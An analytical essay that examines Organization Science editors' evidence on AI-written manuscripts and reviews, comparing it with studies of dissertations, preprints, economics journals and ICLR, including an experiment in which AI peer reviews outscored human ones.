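| Where the authors work | Desk rejection, AI score 0 | Desk rejection, AI score 1 | Rejection after review, AI score 0 | Rejection after review, AI score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one in an English-speaking country | 28% | 47% | 69% | 80% |
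| All elsewhere | 60% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

A team based entirely elsewhere was more likely to get a desk rejection for a manuscript with no AI writing than the other teams were for a fully AI-written one.

Many authors use AI in the hope that better English will make publication easier. If this worked, the AI penalty should be smaller for teams that have more to gain from language help. The editors tested this with an interaction term, which allows the penalty to differ between the two kinds of team. The estimated difference was 0.6 points, with an approximate 95% range from 9 points in favour of the teams based elsewhere to 8 points against them. The editors therefore found no extra benefit, but they can't rule out a modest one.

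An equal penalty in percentage points is also a proportionally larger loss for authors whose chances were already low. For teams with an author in an English-speaking country, the predicted chance of reaching reviewers falls by about a quarter, from 72% to 53%. For teams based entirely elsewhere, it falls by nearly half, from 40% to 21%.

#### After review

Among manuscripts that reached reviewers, the AI penalty seems to disappear for teams with no author in an English-speaking country. For teams that do have one, going from an AI score of 0 to 1 is associated with a rejection rate 10.8 percentage points higher. The interaction term is −14.3 points, so the estimate for the other teams is 10.8 − 14.3, or 3.5 points lower. That is too close to zero to count as a benefit, and by our rough calculation the true figure could be anywhere from 15 points lower to 8 points higher.

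The editors conclude from this only that these authors "are not doubly hurt because they use AI", not that AI helps them. This conclusion fits poorly with the claim in their introduction that such teams may suffer in review when they use AI. Their evidence of harm comes from desk decisions, where the penalty was about the same for everyone.

AI might help these teams after review because reviewers read the whole manuscript closely, so clumsy English hurts an author more with them than with an editor who is screening quickly. Harsher screening by editors could also explain the result. Only about a fifth of the most AI-heavy manuscripts from these teams passed that screening, compared with about half of those from other teams. The ones that passed may have been good enough to make up for any damage from AI.

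Timing is another possible reason, since the regression appears to count undecided manuscripts as not rejected. If AI-heavy manuscripts from these teams arrived disproportionately in the last few months of the data, many had not yet had time to be rejected. The result could also be due to chance, because the interaction only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only 144 manuscripts with AI scores above 70% reached reviewers across all teams.

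#### Language or culture

Thiel calls the link between location and desk rejection "a key finding" that the editors do not explore in depth. The editors suggest that these teams' manuscripts may differ in topic, theory, methods or writing style, but do not test these explanations.

Thiel thinks the barrier is cultural. Reviewers often criticise the writing of non-native authors who can argue in correct English but do not structure the argument as Anglo-American academics expect. Someone who learned to approach a claim through its history and exceptions may not state the main point until page six, by which point an American reviewer has stopped looking for it. AI can translate that manuscript into fluent English without moving the main point. Thiel suggests that non-native authors may be "using the AI editing wrongly", which implies that they would gain more from help with the argument's structure.

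This would explain why AI gave these teams no advantage at desk review, but it fits less easily with the later results. Reviewers also judge the argument, and more closely than an editor who is screening, yet the gap between the two kinds of team shrank from 32 points at desk review to about 8 after peer review. Perhaps editors had already rejected the manuscripts with the least familiar structure. The gap may also have shrunk because reviewers, unlike editors, can't see who the authors are.

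The journal could learn more by dividing the group. If the problem is English, authors in Singapore should do better than authors in countries where few people work in English. If the problem is academic training, authors who earned a doctorate in the United States and then moved abroad should do better than colleagues who trained locally. Neither comparison would rule out editors' bias against unfamiliar universities. To rule that out, editors would have to screen some manuscripts without seeing the cover letter.

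### Newcomers

The editors name "new entrants to the field" as the other group most likely to write with AI, and conclude that AI helps these newcomers little in review. The main text contains no numbers for either claim. None of its six tables includes authors' experience, and the graphs do not separate newcomers from others.

The editors measured a team's experience by adding up its members' submissions to Organization Science over the past 15 years. This measures familiarity with one journal, so a well-known economist submitting there for the first time looks like a newcomer, while a doctoral student looks experienced when writing with a supervisor who has submitted there ten times. Larger teams also tend to have higher totals.

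The appendix links light AI use (scores of 15–30%) to slightly more experienced teams, but newcomers may still have been more likely to use AI heavily.

To show that AI doesn't help newcomers, the editors would need to test an interaction with author experience, as they did with location. The result might well differ from the one for location. An inexperienced author could use AI to learn what the journal's theory sections usually look like, or could trust AI too much because they can't yet recognize a good one.

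### Schools that responded to the UTD list

The evidence on schools bears more directly on the increase, because the editors compared numbers of submissions. They wanted to know whether pressure to publish in listed journals had amplified the effect of AI. Universities do not announce their publication incentives, so the editors inferred them from how each school's output changed after the UTD list appeared in 2005:

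1. For each school, they calculated the average yearly number of articles in the UTD journals for 1990–2004 and for 2005–2020.
2. They classed a school as a UTD Responder if its average had risen by more than the median.
3. They matched each Responder with a school that had published about as much before 2005 but did not qualify as a Responder. This gave them 48 pairs.
4. They counted each school's monthly submissions to Organization Science since 2021 and compared the change after ChatGPT's launch between the two groups.

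Suppose a Responder went from 0.4 to 0.6 submissions a month, while its match went from 0.3 to 0.4. The Responder gained 0.2 and the match 0.1, so the Responder's extra gain is 0.1. School fixed effects remove lasting differences in how much each school submits, and month fixed effects remove changes that added the same number of submissions at every school.

The average extra gain was about 0.1 submissions a month, or 1.2 a year, for each Responder. We calculated the ranges from the published standard errors.

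| AI score | Responders' extra gain per month | Approximate 95% range | Without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 0.101 | 0.023 to 0.179 | 0.067 |
| 0–15% | −0.005 | −0.062 to 0.052 | −0.009 |
| 15–30% | 0.060 | 0.029 to 0.091 | 0.048 |
| 30–70% | 0.032 | 0.012 to 0.052 | 0.024 |
| Above 70% | 0.014 | −0.002 to 0.030 | 0.007 |

#### Mostly light AI use

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that incentives help to explain AI adoption and "in particular, heavy reliance on AI writing". Their own figures are stronger evidence of light use. About 59% of the extra gain came from papers scoring 15–30%, a range in which the editors believe authors still do most of the creative work. Papers scoring above 70% made up only 14% of the extra gain, and their part of it is not significant at the 5% level. Of all submissions scoring above 15% since ChatGPT's launch, 39% scored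 15–30% and 24% scored above 70%, so the Responders' extra papers relied less on AI than the journal's AI-written papers in general.

This weakens the editors' link between incentives and poor papers. They introduce the test as a way to find out what drives the rise in low-quality submissions, but manuscripts in the 15–30% band did at least as well with editors as those with little or no AI writing. The Responders' manuscripts may have done worse than others in the band, but the editors did not publish rejection rates for these schools.

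#### A small part of the increase

Submissions to the journal rose by an average of 23 papers a month after ChatGPT's launch. The Responders' extra gain, about five papers a month in all, makes up about a fifth of that rise. Even that share holds only if AI and incentives caused the whole difference between the groups.

Incentives could matter more than the comparison suggests. The editors describe the comparison schools as lacking "counting" incentives, but they chose those schools only because their output had grown less. Many of the schools probably count publications too, and an effect shared by both groups wouldn't show up in the comparison.

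#### Larger schools gain more papers

A more serious problem is that the editors measured growth in numbers of papers rather than percentages. If two schools both increase their submissions by a quarter, the one that already submits more will gain more papers. By the editors' definition, responders published more in the years before ChatGPT, and they presumably submitted more as well. The fixed effects for schools remove the difference in starting levels, but not the larger gain that results from starting higher.

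The journal-wide counts give a rough idea of how much this could matter. For every 100 papers a month the journal received before the launch, it received about 72 with little or no AI writing afterwards and 52 with more. If every school followed that pattern, and the average Responder started out submitting 0.2 more papers a month than its match (two to three more a year), the Responders would have gained about 0.10 more AI-written papers a month than the other schools, almost exactly what the editors found. They would also have lost about 0.06 more papers a month with little or no AI writing, for a net extra gain of about 0.05.

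Both the loss in the lowest band and the total gain fall within the ranges in the table, although the loss is close to the limit. The published results therefore don't rule out that Responders took up AI at the same rate as everyone else but had more papers to write with it. The editors could settle this by comparing the groups' percentage growth or publishing how many papers each group submitted before ChatGPT.

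#### Four schools

Without mainland China and Hong Kong, the Responders' extra gain was no longer significant at the 5% level, although the editors describe the results as "directionally similar".

Four schools made this difference. The full test has 6,048 observations for 96 schools, or 63 per school, and the smaller test has 252 fewer observations, which is 63 for each of the four. If all four were Responders, each gained about half a submission a month more than the comparison schools, roughly seven times the average gain for the other Responders.

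It isn't clear whether the test is better with or without the four schools. Leaving them out removes a distortion if they grew because they were hiring many researchers, but it removes some of the effect the editors were looking for if they grew because they put unusual pressure on their staff to publish.

Hiring could distort the comparison elsewhere too, because a school counts as a Responder if its output rose for any reason, including a larger faculty or a new research programme. The list appeared for all schools at once, and the two groups differ because of what the schools did afterwards, although the editors call the list's introduction "a unique natural experiment" in their follow-up essay in Organization Science. Schools that had been expanding until 2020 might well have kept expanding after 2022 without ChatGPT. The regression doesn't test whether Responders' submissions were already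 growing faster in 2021 and 2022.

The editors call their measure of incentives noisy and ask for "further, more rigorous analysis". In the essay, they say that the analysis is not perfect and that they did not run it to assign blame. A better study would measure the incentives directly, for example by using the size of each school's publication bonuses, which the editors want universities to disclose.

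### What doctoral dissertations add

Dissertations are a useful comparison because a doctoral student normally submits only one, however quickly AI helps to produce it. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran Pangram on the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who earned STEM doctorates at US universities between January 2019 and May 2026. They found no AI writing before 2023. The share of abstracts with AI writing was 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*, a Chinese summary of Nature's news story about the study. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%.

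AI writing can therefore spread through a large body of research without adding papers.

The percentages are not comparable with the journal's. Gross and colleagues used a later version of Pangram and sorted abstracts only into those with and without AI writing. Gross told Nature that Pangram classified nine in ten of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written, so the study probably counts few abstracts that AI only lightly edited. Its main analysis also leaves out business schools.

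The use of AI writing can differ a great deal between fields. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the same researchers analysed US philosophy dissertations at the request of the philosopher Justin Weinberg. They found AI writing in 7.8% of the abstracts from 2025 and 11.1% of those available so far from 2026.

The dissertation study supports the editors' finding about language with a better measure. Gross and colleagues looked up where some of the graduates had gone to secondary school or taken their first degree, which indicates a person's first language better than their current workplace does. Students from non-English-speaking countries used AI writing more often, as did students in lower-ranked programmes.

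Graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year. 李 reports that among graduates with a first degree from the United States, AI users were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry. The link with academic jobs was weaker for those who had taken their first degree elsewhere. This pattern doesn't fit easily with pressure to publish as the main reason for using AI, because one might then expect the most AI writing from students who wanted academic careers.

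But writing quickly brings less reward for a dissertation than for a journal article, because producing more dissertations doesn't help anyone get tenure. Gross suggests that students who plan to leave academia may use AI more because they don't expect anyone to judge them by their dissertations. Students who stay might write the dissertation carefully and still use AI to produce more articles later. Gross also raises the possibility that relying on AI during a doctorate weakens research skills, though the study can't show whether this happened.

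Gross and colleagues also searched nearly all the dissertations for acknowledgements of AI use. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations contained one. Asking authors whether they used AI would therefore be a poor way to find out which groups rely on it.

### How many papers each author sent

Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were more likely to submit AI-heavy manuscripts, but the editors did not report how many manuscripts these teams sent before and after ChatGPT, so it is unclear how many of the additional papers came from them. Newcomers may also have used more AI. The Responders sent more additional papers than similar schools, perhaps only because they were already sending more.

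The editors did not report the number of submissions per author either. They suggest that academics are producing more papers because writing has become easier and publication is rewarded. If so, the increase should come mainly from the same people submitting more often. A growing field, or a tool that helps hesitant authors finish a first manuscript, would instead bring in more people.

The published totals suggest that a typical first author sent Organization Science few papers. The 6,957 initial submissions came from 11,887 authors. If teams averaged three members, each author took part in fewer than two submissions on average in just over five years. The editors' comparison of manuscripts by the same first author covers 2,447 manuscripts, about 35% of the total, so most of the others presumably came from first authors who submitted only once.

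A small number of people could still account for the rise in submissions. The journal received about 900 more papers after ChatGPT's launch than it would have at its earlier monthly rate. Repeat first authors submitted 2,447 manuscripts, so all the extra papers could have come from them. Someone who writes five papers a year with AI might also send each to a different journal and appear only once in Organization Science's files.

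The number of potential authors is growing too. Thiel points out that the Academy of Management, the field's main professional association, hopes to expand from about 21,000 members to 30,000 by 2030. Many of the new members will want to publish.

The editors could use the journal's files to count how many people submitted each year and how many manuscripts each person sent. If the typical author still sends one paper every few years, the rise comes from more people submitting, and a limit on submissions per person would do little to reduce the total.

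## Whether other journals and conferences show the same pattern

Most of the evidence from other outlets counts preprints or published papers, which are not quite the same as journal submissions. Preprints can increase because researchers write more papers or because more researchers post their drafts online. The number of published papers depends on how many journals choose to publish. Submission totals across journals count some papers more than once. A paper that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts as four submissions. If journals reject more papers and do so faster, as Organization Science has done, submissions can rise even if researchers write no more papers than before.

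### Researchers who started using AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues followed individual researchers on the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). Their paper, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024.

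The team built a detector by having GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and comparing word frequencies in the two versions. They treated the month of a researcher's first flagged abstract as the month that person adopted AI. They then compared adopters' output before and after that month with that of similar researchers who had not adopted it. They left out core AI research, where the number of papers was growing fast anyway.

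Adopters posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. Gartenberg and colleagues cite the arXiv figure, although SSRN is closer to management research. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, 43% on arXiv and 89% on each of the other two servers. Researchers whose names the study classed as Caucasian, at institutions in English-speaking countries, posted 24% to 46% more.

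Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption this way can produce such gains even if AI has no effect. Suppose a researcher posts two papers a month on average, and the detector flags each paper with a probability of 20%, whoever wrote it. The month before the first flag must have no flagged papers, and months with few papers are the most likely to have none flagged. If monthly output varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution), the researcher posts 1.6 papers on average in that month. Output then returns to two a month. Because the original study used the month before the first flag as its baseline, this researcher's output would seem to rise by 25%.

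Renault and colleagues also repeated the arXiv analysis, replacing the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Researchers seemed to post about 45% more papers after first using one of these words, compared with 43% more after their first AI flag (both figures converted from logarithms).

The original team's August reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), accepts that the false gain exists but argues that it is too small to explain their result. They point out that a search for common words would also pick up a real surge, because someone who suddenly posts more papers is more likely to use any given word. When they flagged papers at random, exactly as often as their detector did, the gain with the detector was still 13% to 20% larger than with the random flags, depending on the threshold. When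 they added researchers who had not yet adopted AI to the comparison group, the gain was about 7%. In a simpler comparison, people who adopted AI in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, but that includes any general growth over the two years.

The original 36% therefore looks too high, and the more careful estimates range from 7% to 25%. None of these estimates separates the effect of AI from researchers' reasons for adopting it. Even if every author in a field had written 25% more, total output would have risen by much less than the 42% increase at Organization Science.

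The data are also old, ending in June 2024, before the first models trained to reason at length. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of social and behavioural scientists by Filimonovic and colleagues, in which AI adopters' output was 15% higher in 2023 and 36% higher in 2024. That study also inferred adoption from the text, but its results suggest that the gain was growing.

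### Total numbers of preprints

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used only arXiv's monthly counts and the metadata for each preprint, without AI detectors. Outside computer science, the number of new preprints grew by 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate of 9%, so three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the combined total for those fields. The number of new computer science preprints grew by 24% a year.

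This is consistent with what Kusumegi and colleagues found. If a fifth of researchers had adopted AI and each had posted 7% more, the total would have risen by 1.4%, too little to notice in counts that vary by several percent from month to month.

Growth outside computer science then jumped between December 2025 and February 2026. From December to September, these fields produced 17% more preprints than expected from their earlier trend. In mathematics the number more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi links the jump to AI agents released in late 2025, which can carry out long research tasks with little supervision. For Contaldi's own paper, an agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi thinks this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

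The differences between fields support this explanation better than the timing does. Fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk grew most. In particle physics, annual growth in theoretical papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. But in the one survey Contaldi could find, mathematicians ranked last in using a popular AI coding agent, so heavy use of that product can't explain why mathematics grew fastest.

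The pattern was different in economics and quantitative finance, the arXiv categories nearest to management. The number of preprints was already growing by 16% a year, and Contaldi dates the acceleration to around the end of 2024. The two categories had only 418 preprints in September 2026, and some of the growth may come from economists who used to post their papers elsewhere.

Contaldi also examined whether more people were writing or the same people were writing more, which Organization Science's published totals don't show. In mathematics, two thirds of the increase between the two Septembers came from a larger number of distinct authors, and less than a fifth from more papers per author. A few prolific people are therefore unlikely to account for the increase. However, this doesn't show that the additional authors were new researchers, because the comparison covers single months. Someone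 who used to post one paper a year and now posts three is much more likely to appear in any given September, and counts as an additional author if they appear only in the later one.

Researchers also needed fewer co-authors. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, mathematics papers with a single author increased by 70%, while those with several authors increased by 33%. Organization Science's editors could look for the same shift in their files without a detector.

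### Economics papers and journals

In June 2026 the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham published *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, which compared growth rates in 2022–24 with those in 2024–26. Annual growth in economics preprints on arXiv rose from 14% to 19%. Annual growth in working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that lets only its affiliated researchers post, rose from 5% to 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham concluded that growth had picked up, but by far too little to be a deluge.

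Only SSRN showed a clear acceleration, and it may be larger than it looks. Goldsmith-Pinkham reconstructed SSRN's totals from archived copies of its website, which give the cumulative number of economics and finance papers on the server. That total grew by about 5% a year from 2020 to 2025 and more recently by about 10%. For a total's growth to rise from 5% to 10% a year, the number of papers added each year must at least double. The other series count new papers directly, so their growth rates are not comparable with SSRN's. Goldsmith-Pinkham calls the SSRN figures the softest evidence of the four because there were only a handful of archived copies.

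By September the evidence had changed somewhat. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reported AI writing in 25–50% of working papers that summer and substantial growth in the latest counts, though not in every series. It described submission data from economics and finance conferences and from journal editors as "a less dramatic story".

Economists therefore adopted AI writing about as widely as researchers submitting to Organization Science, but submissions in economics grew less sharply. One would expect this if most economists were using AI to write papers they would have written anyway.

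#### Submission fees

Goldsmith-Pinkham also collected submission counts for five American Economic Association journals. The counts had risen in recent years, but part of the rise was a recovery from an earlier fall. The American Economic Review, the association's leading journal, still received fewer papers in 2025 than in 2018. Two of the others, which publish applied economics and economic policy, showed clear recent growth.

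Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that a higher submission fee may have caused the earlier fall. The association's fee was $200 in 2015, or $100 for members, and reached $300, or $200 for members, between 2019 and 2020. If a fee of this size deters authors whose papers have little chance of acceptance, it could also protect a journal from papers that take almost no effort to write.

The evidence that a higher fee reduces submissions is thin. Submissions to the American Economic Review peaked in 2018 and were already lower in 2019, perhaps before the fee went up, and the pandemic followed soon after. A comparison with economics journals that kept their fees unchanged would show how much the fee mattered. But a fee that deterred authors in 2020 might not deter them now, because an author who saves months of work by using AI can more easily afford $300.

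Another explanation Goldsmith-Pinkham gives for the calmer picture in economics is that economists have to present and defend their papers in front of colleagues, which makes it risky to submit work they barely understand. Goldsmith-Pinkham contrasts this with interviews of ten groups of researchers whose papers ICLR had desk-rejected. Only one group could answer all the questions about its own paper, although the interviewers had not chosen a representative sample.

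### AI conferences

Submissions have grown fastest at AI conferences. ICLR received 489 papers for its 2017 conference and 11,663 for 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Kusumegi and colleagues counted 7,243 for 2024. ICLR received 19,525 for 2026, according to the conference retrospective cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Submissions therefore rose by about 61% from 2024 to 2025 and 67% from 2025 to 2026.

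AI researchers gained a new writing tool just as their subject became much more popular, so the growth in their submissions is weak evidence of the tool's own effect. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* warns that the counts do not show that automation caused the rise, and *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the rise to institutional changes at ICLR.

Goldsmith-Pinkham found that machine-learning preprints on arXiv grew by a steady 18% a year from 2022 to 2026, far more slowly than ICLR's submissions. Many of the conference's additional papers may therefore be ones that authors would once have sent elsewhere, or that other conferences had rejected. Others may never have been posted as preprints.

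The economist Samsun Knight's *Flooded gateways* (2026), as reported by Wang and colleagues, also covers ICLR and estimates that annual growth in submissions rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% afterwards. The 59% agrees with the counts above, but the 25% depends heavily on the years chosen. If submissions grew by 59% in the first round after ChatGPT, there must have been about 4,550 in the previous round. By our calculation, submissions had then grown by an average of about 45% a year since 2017. Growth still accelerated after ChatGPT, but by much less than Knight's figures suggest.

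In a sample of 18,787 submissions, Knight also found that acceptance had become a weaker predictor of a paper's later citations. Knight proposes that this happened because reviewers had less attention for each paper and good prose no longer helped them pick out good work. *Execution and Evaluation* found a similar decline for papers built around mathematical proofs, which make up about 12% of ICLR's submissions. The correlation between these papers' review scores and their citation rank within the same year fell from 0.55 for 2019–2023 to 0.38 for 2024–2025.

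Part of this decline may reflect the papers' age. A paper from 2025 has had little time to collect citations, and early counts depend more on luck and publicity. To rule this out, one would compare each year's papers at the same age, for example by their citations in the first 12 months.

ICLR also differs from a journal in that more submissions lead to more publications, as long as its acceptance rate holds. It accepted 27% of submissions in 2026, within the range of 26% to 33% for 2017–2025. Organization Science has mostly responded to its rise in submissions by rejecting more papers.

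### Harder words and weaker papers

The change in language at Organization Science has close parallels elsewhere. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same Flesch formula as the journal's editors and found that AI-assisted abstracts were harder to read on all three preprint servers. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21 million abstracts published from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. The shift occurred across disciplines and in journals of every rank, and was strongest among authors working outside English-speaking countries. Readability at Organization Science began to fall more than a year earlier, but Lin and colleagues studied published abstracts, which lag behind submissions.

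Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether difficult language is a sign of good research. Among preprints without detected AI writing, those with harder abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely. The reviewers' scores for ICLR's 2024 submissions showed the same reversal.

Their explanation is that complex prose used to take skill and effort, so it was a rough sign of a careful author, but anyone can now produce it with AI. A simpler possibility is that the AI-assisted abstracts that are hardest to read are the ones AI rewrote most, since AI tends to make abstracts harder to read. The reversal would then show that papers with more AI writing do worse, as they do at Organization Science, whether or not complex prose has lost its value as a signal.

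*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, November 2026) found much less change in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics and the life and health sciences. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, including "establish" and "underscore", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". But most of the other trends measured, such as the use of scientific terms and the standardisation of sections, had begun years earlier and continued.

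The study is consistent with the readability results, since replacing "happen" with longer words is enough to lower a Flesch score. But it is evidence against the idea that AI has already changed how scientists in these fields structure their papers. It is less informative about whether the research became worse, because none of these measures assesses an argument, and it covers no social science.

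Editors at other journals disagree about quality. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel of journal editors at a statistics conference in August 2026. Minge Xie said that the American Statistical Association's journals had seen substantial growth in submissions, probably in part because of AI. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* said he was receiving more papers whose parts did not fit together and had become quicker to reject them. He could not tell whether AI was responsible.

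Xie also said that conscientious authors were using AI to improve their presentation, which made their papers harder to reject at the first screening, so more of them went on to associate editors. At Organization Science, by contrast, editors desk-rejected the most AI-heavy manuscripts far more often than the rest. These accounts could both be true if statisticians use AI mainly to tidy their prose, since light AI use carried no penalty at Organization Science. The panel did not agree on what caused the growth or how it affected quality.

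Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, shares the impression of Organization Science's editors. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Wexler says that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" while the argument underneath falls short. Wexler gives no numbers, so this doesn't show how common such papers are.

### Which parts of the pattern recur

The table compares growth rates across outlets. We calculated the first three from published totals.

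| Outlet | What it counts | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization Science | Submissions | 2022–23 to 2024–25 | 19% |
| Journals on the ScholarOne system | Decisions on submissions | 2022 to 2025 | 13% |
| ICLR | Submissions | 2024 to 2026 | 64% |
| arXiv, economics and quantitative finance | Preprints | January 2022 to November 2025 | 16% |
| arXiv, all fields outside computer science | Preprints | January 2022 to November 2025 | 8% |
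| NBER | Working papers | 2024 to 2026 | 9% |

Journals on ScholarOne are the best comparison because there are many of them and the ScholarOne figures are close to a count of submissions. At the same growth rate, submissions to Organization Science would have risen by about 27% between the editors' two periods. They rose by 42%, so roughly two thirds of the increase may reflect a general rise across journals. The rest would need an explanation specific to the journal or its field.

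AI writing has spread almost everywhere researchers have looked. He and Bu found that it increased in leading journals in all four broad areas they studied, though less in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. It grew faster in countries where English is not the main language, and fastest in China. The increase in longer words is just as widespread. Papers with a lot of AI writing also do poorly at ICLR and among preprints, but these are different fields with different standards.

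Far fewer fields and venues saw a surge in papers soon after ChatGPT. The surge is clear at ICLR, modest in economics and absent from arXiv's other fields, taken together, until the winter of 2025–26. At Organization Science, growth seems to have slowed after 2024, before AI agents became common. The editors' data end in February 2026, just as preprints in many other fields began to climb, so their 42% figure excludes any increase from AI agents since then.

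## The load on reviewers and editors, and attempts to limit it

Organization Science has coped with the surge mainly by recruiting more volunteers. Gartenberg and colleagues report that the number of deputy editors rose from six to eleven and the number of active senior editors from about 30 to 60. The average deputy editor and the average reviewer therefore have about as much work as before, and some senior editors have less. But the work is unevenly distributed. An equal split of the recent total of about 1,570 initial submissions a year would give each deputy editor 143, while some handle more than 250, roughly one every working day.

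Nearly all of the extra work is desk rejection. We estimate from the report's counts that the journal sent about 60 manuscripts a month to reviewers before ChatGPT's launch and 63 afterwards, while desk rejections rose from about 35 a month to 57. Stricter screening largely kept the extra submissions from reaching reviewers. The number of submissions alone does not easily explain why the journal doubled its senior editors, since the number of manuscripts under review hardly changed. The journal probably added some of them to speed up decisions. The editors do not report how many hours any of this work takes.

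### AI in the reviews

More than 30% of the journal's reviews now show some AI writing. The fastest-growing group is reviews with AI scores between 30% and 70%. Reviews written mainly by AI are still rare, and apparently only 118 of the 10,389 reviews scored above 70%.

Gartenberg and colleagues counted words from five lists to find out what reviewers wrote about. The theory list, for example, includes "mechanism", "framework" and "proposition", and the data list includes "sample" and "panel". They then compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits, such as always asking for more theory. The table shows the estimated difference between a review with an AI score of 0 and one with a score of 1. We calculated the ranges from the published standard errors.

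| Feature of the review | Difference | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Readability (Flesch) | −2.39 SD | −2.61 to −2.17 |
| Attention to theory | +0.25 SD | 0.04 to 0.46 |
| Attention to contribution | +0.13 SD | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Attention to clarity | −0.02 SD | −0.22 to 0.19 |
| Attention to data | −0.28 SD | −0.49 to −0.07 |
| Attention to statistical analysis | −0.10 SD | −0.31 to 0.11 |
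| Length | +27 words | −68 to 121 |

Measured in standard deviations, the drop in the reviews' readability is very large, more than twice the drop between abstracts by the same author. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a 1,100-word review averages out long and short sentences better than a 200-word abstract does. Reviews therefore probably vary less in readability, so one standard deviation is fewer points on the Flesch scale.

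The shifts in topic are modest, and the vocabulary of AI models may explain part of them. If a model often uses the words "framework" and "mechanism", its reviews will score higher on theory than human reviews that make the same criticisms. Having people code a sample of the reviews by topic would show how much of the shift is real.

Gartenberg and colleagues also call AI reviews "much narrower than human ones". They plotted the reviews by their mix of topics and found that those with scores above 70% lay closer together than those with a score of 0. AI reviews therefore resemble one another more, though any single one may still cover as many topics as a human review. This matters most when two or three reviewers of the same manuscript all use AI, because its authors then get less varied feedback.

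#### No visible effect on decisions

Manuscripts with more AI-written text in their reviews were about as likely to be rejected as others. The estimated difference in the chance of rejection between fully human and fully AI-written reviews is 3 to 5 percentage points, but the range runs from about 9 points less rejection to 17 points more, so there could still be an effect large enough to matter to authors.

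The editors think it very likely that their colleagues ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. Thiel sees the same result as a mild argument for AI reviewing, because even uncontrolled use did not distort the outcomes. The result would also be the same if AI-assisted reviewers recommended what they would have recommended anyway. The journal has every reviewer's recommendation, so the editors could check whether they follow AI-written recommendations less often than human ones.

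The editors suggest overload as one reason reviewers use AI. That may be true across the field, but reviewers at Organization Science had no more work from the journal than before. Reviewers at other venues have used AI more. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that an AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half.

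### An experiment in which AI reviews did better

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reached a very different conclusion about AI reviews. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review drafts before authors send them to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

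Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it received the same manuscript and instructions as the human reviewers. In the other, it received a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI review with the human one in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

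King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher than the human review in 87% to 100% of the pairs, overall and in each of seven areas such as methods, theory and sources. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources.

An AI judge may simply favor AI prose. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead when the researchers had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI was involved, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, but these covered only ten pairs of reviews, so the human evidence comes from very few manuscripts. When the AI judge also received the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134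 pairs.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several weaknesses that critics have found in the study's design: the sample contained little qualitative work, an AI model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and the former editors may not have been experts on the manuscripts' topics. The first weakness matters for Organization Science, which publishes a good deal of qualitative work. Erz nevertheless believes AI models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them to review drafts before showing the drafts to colleagues.

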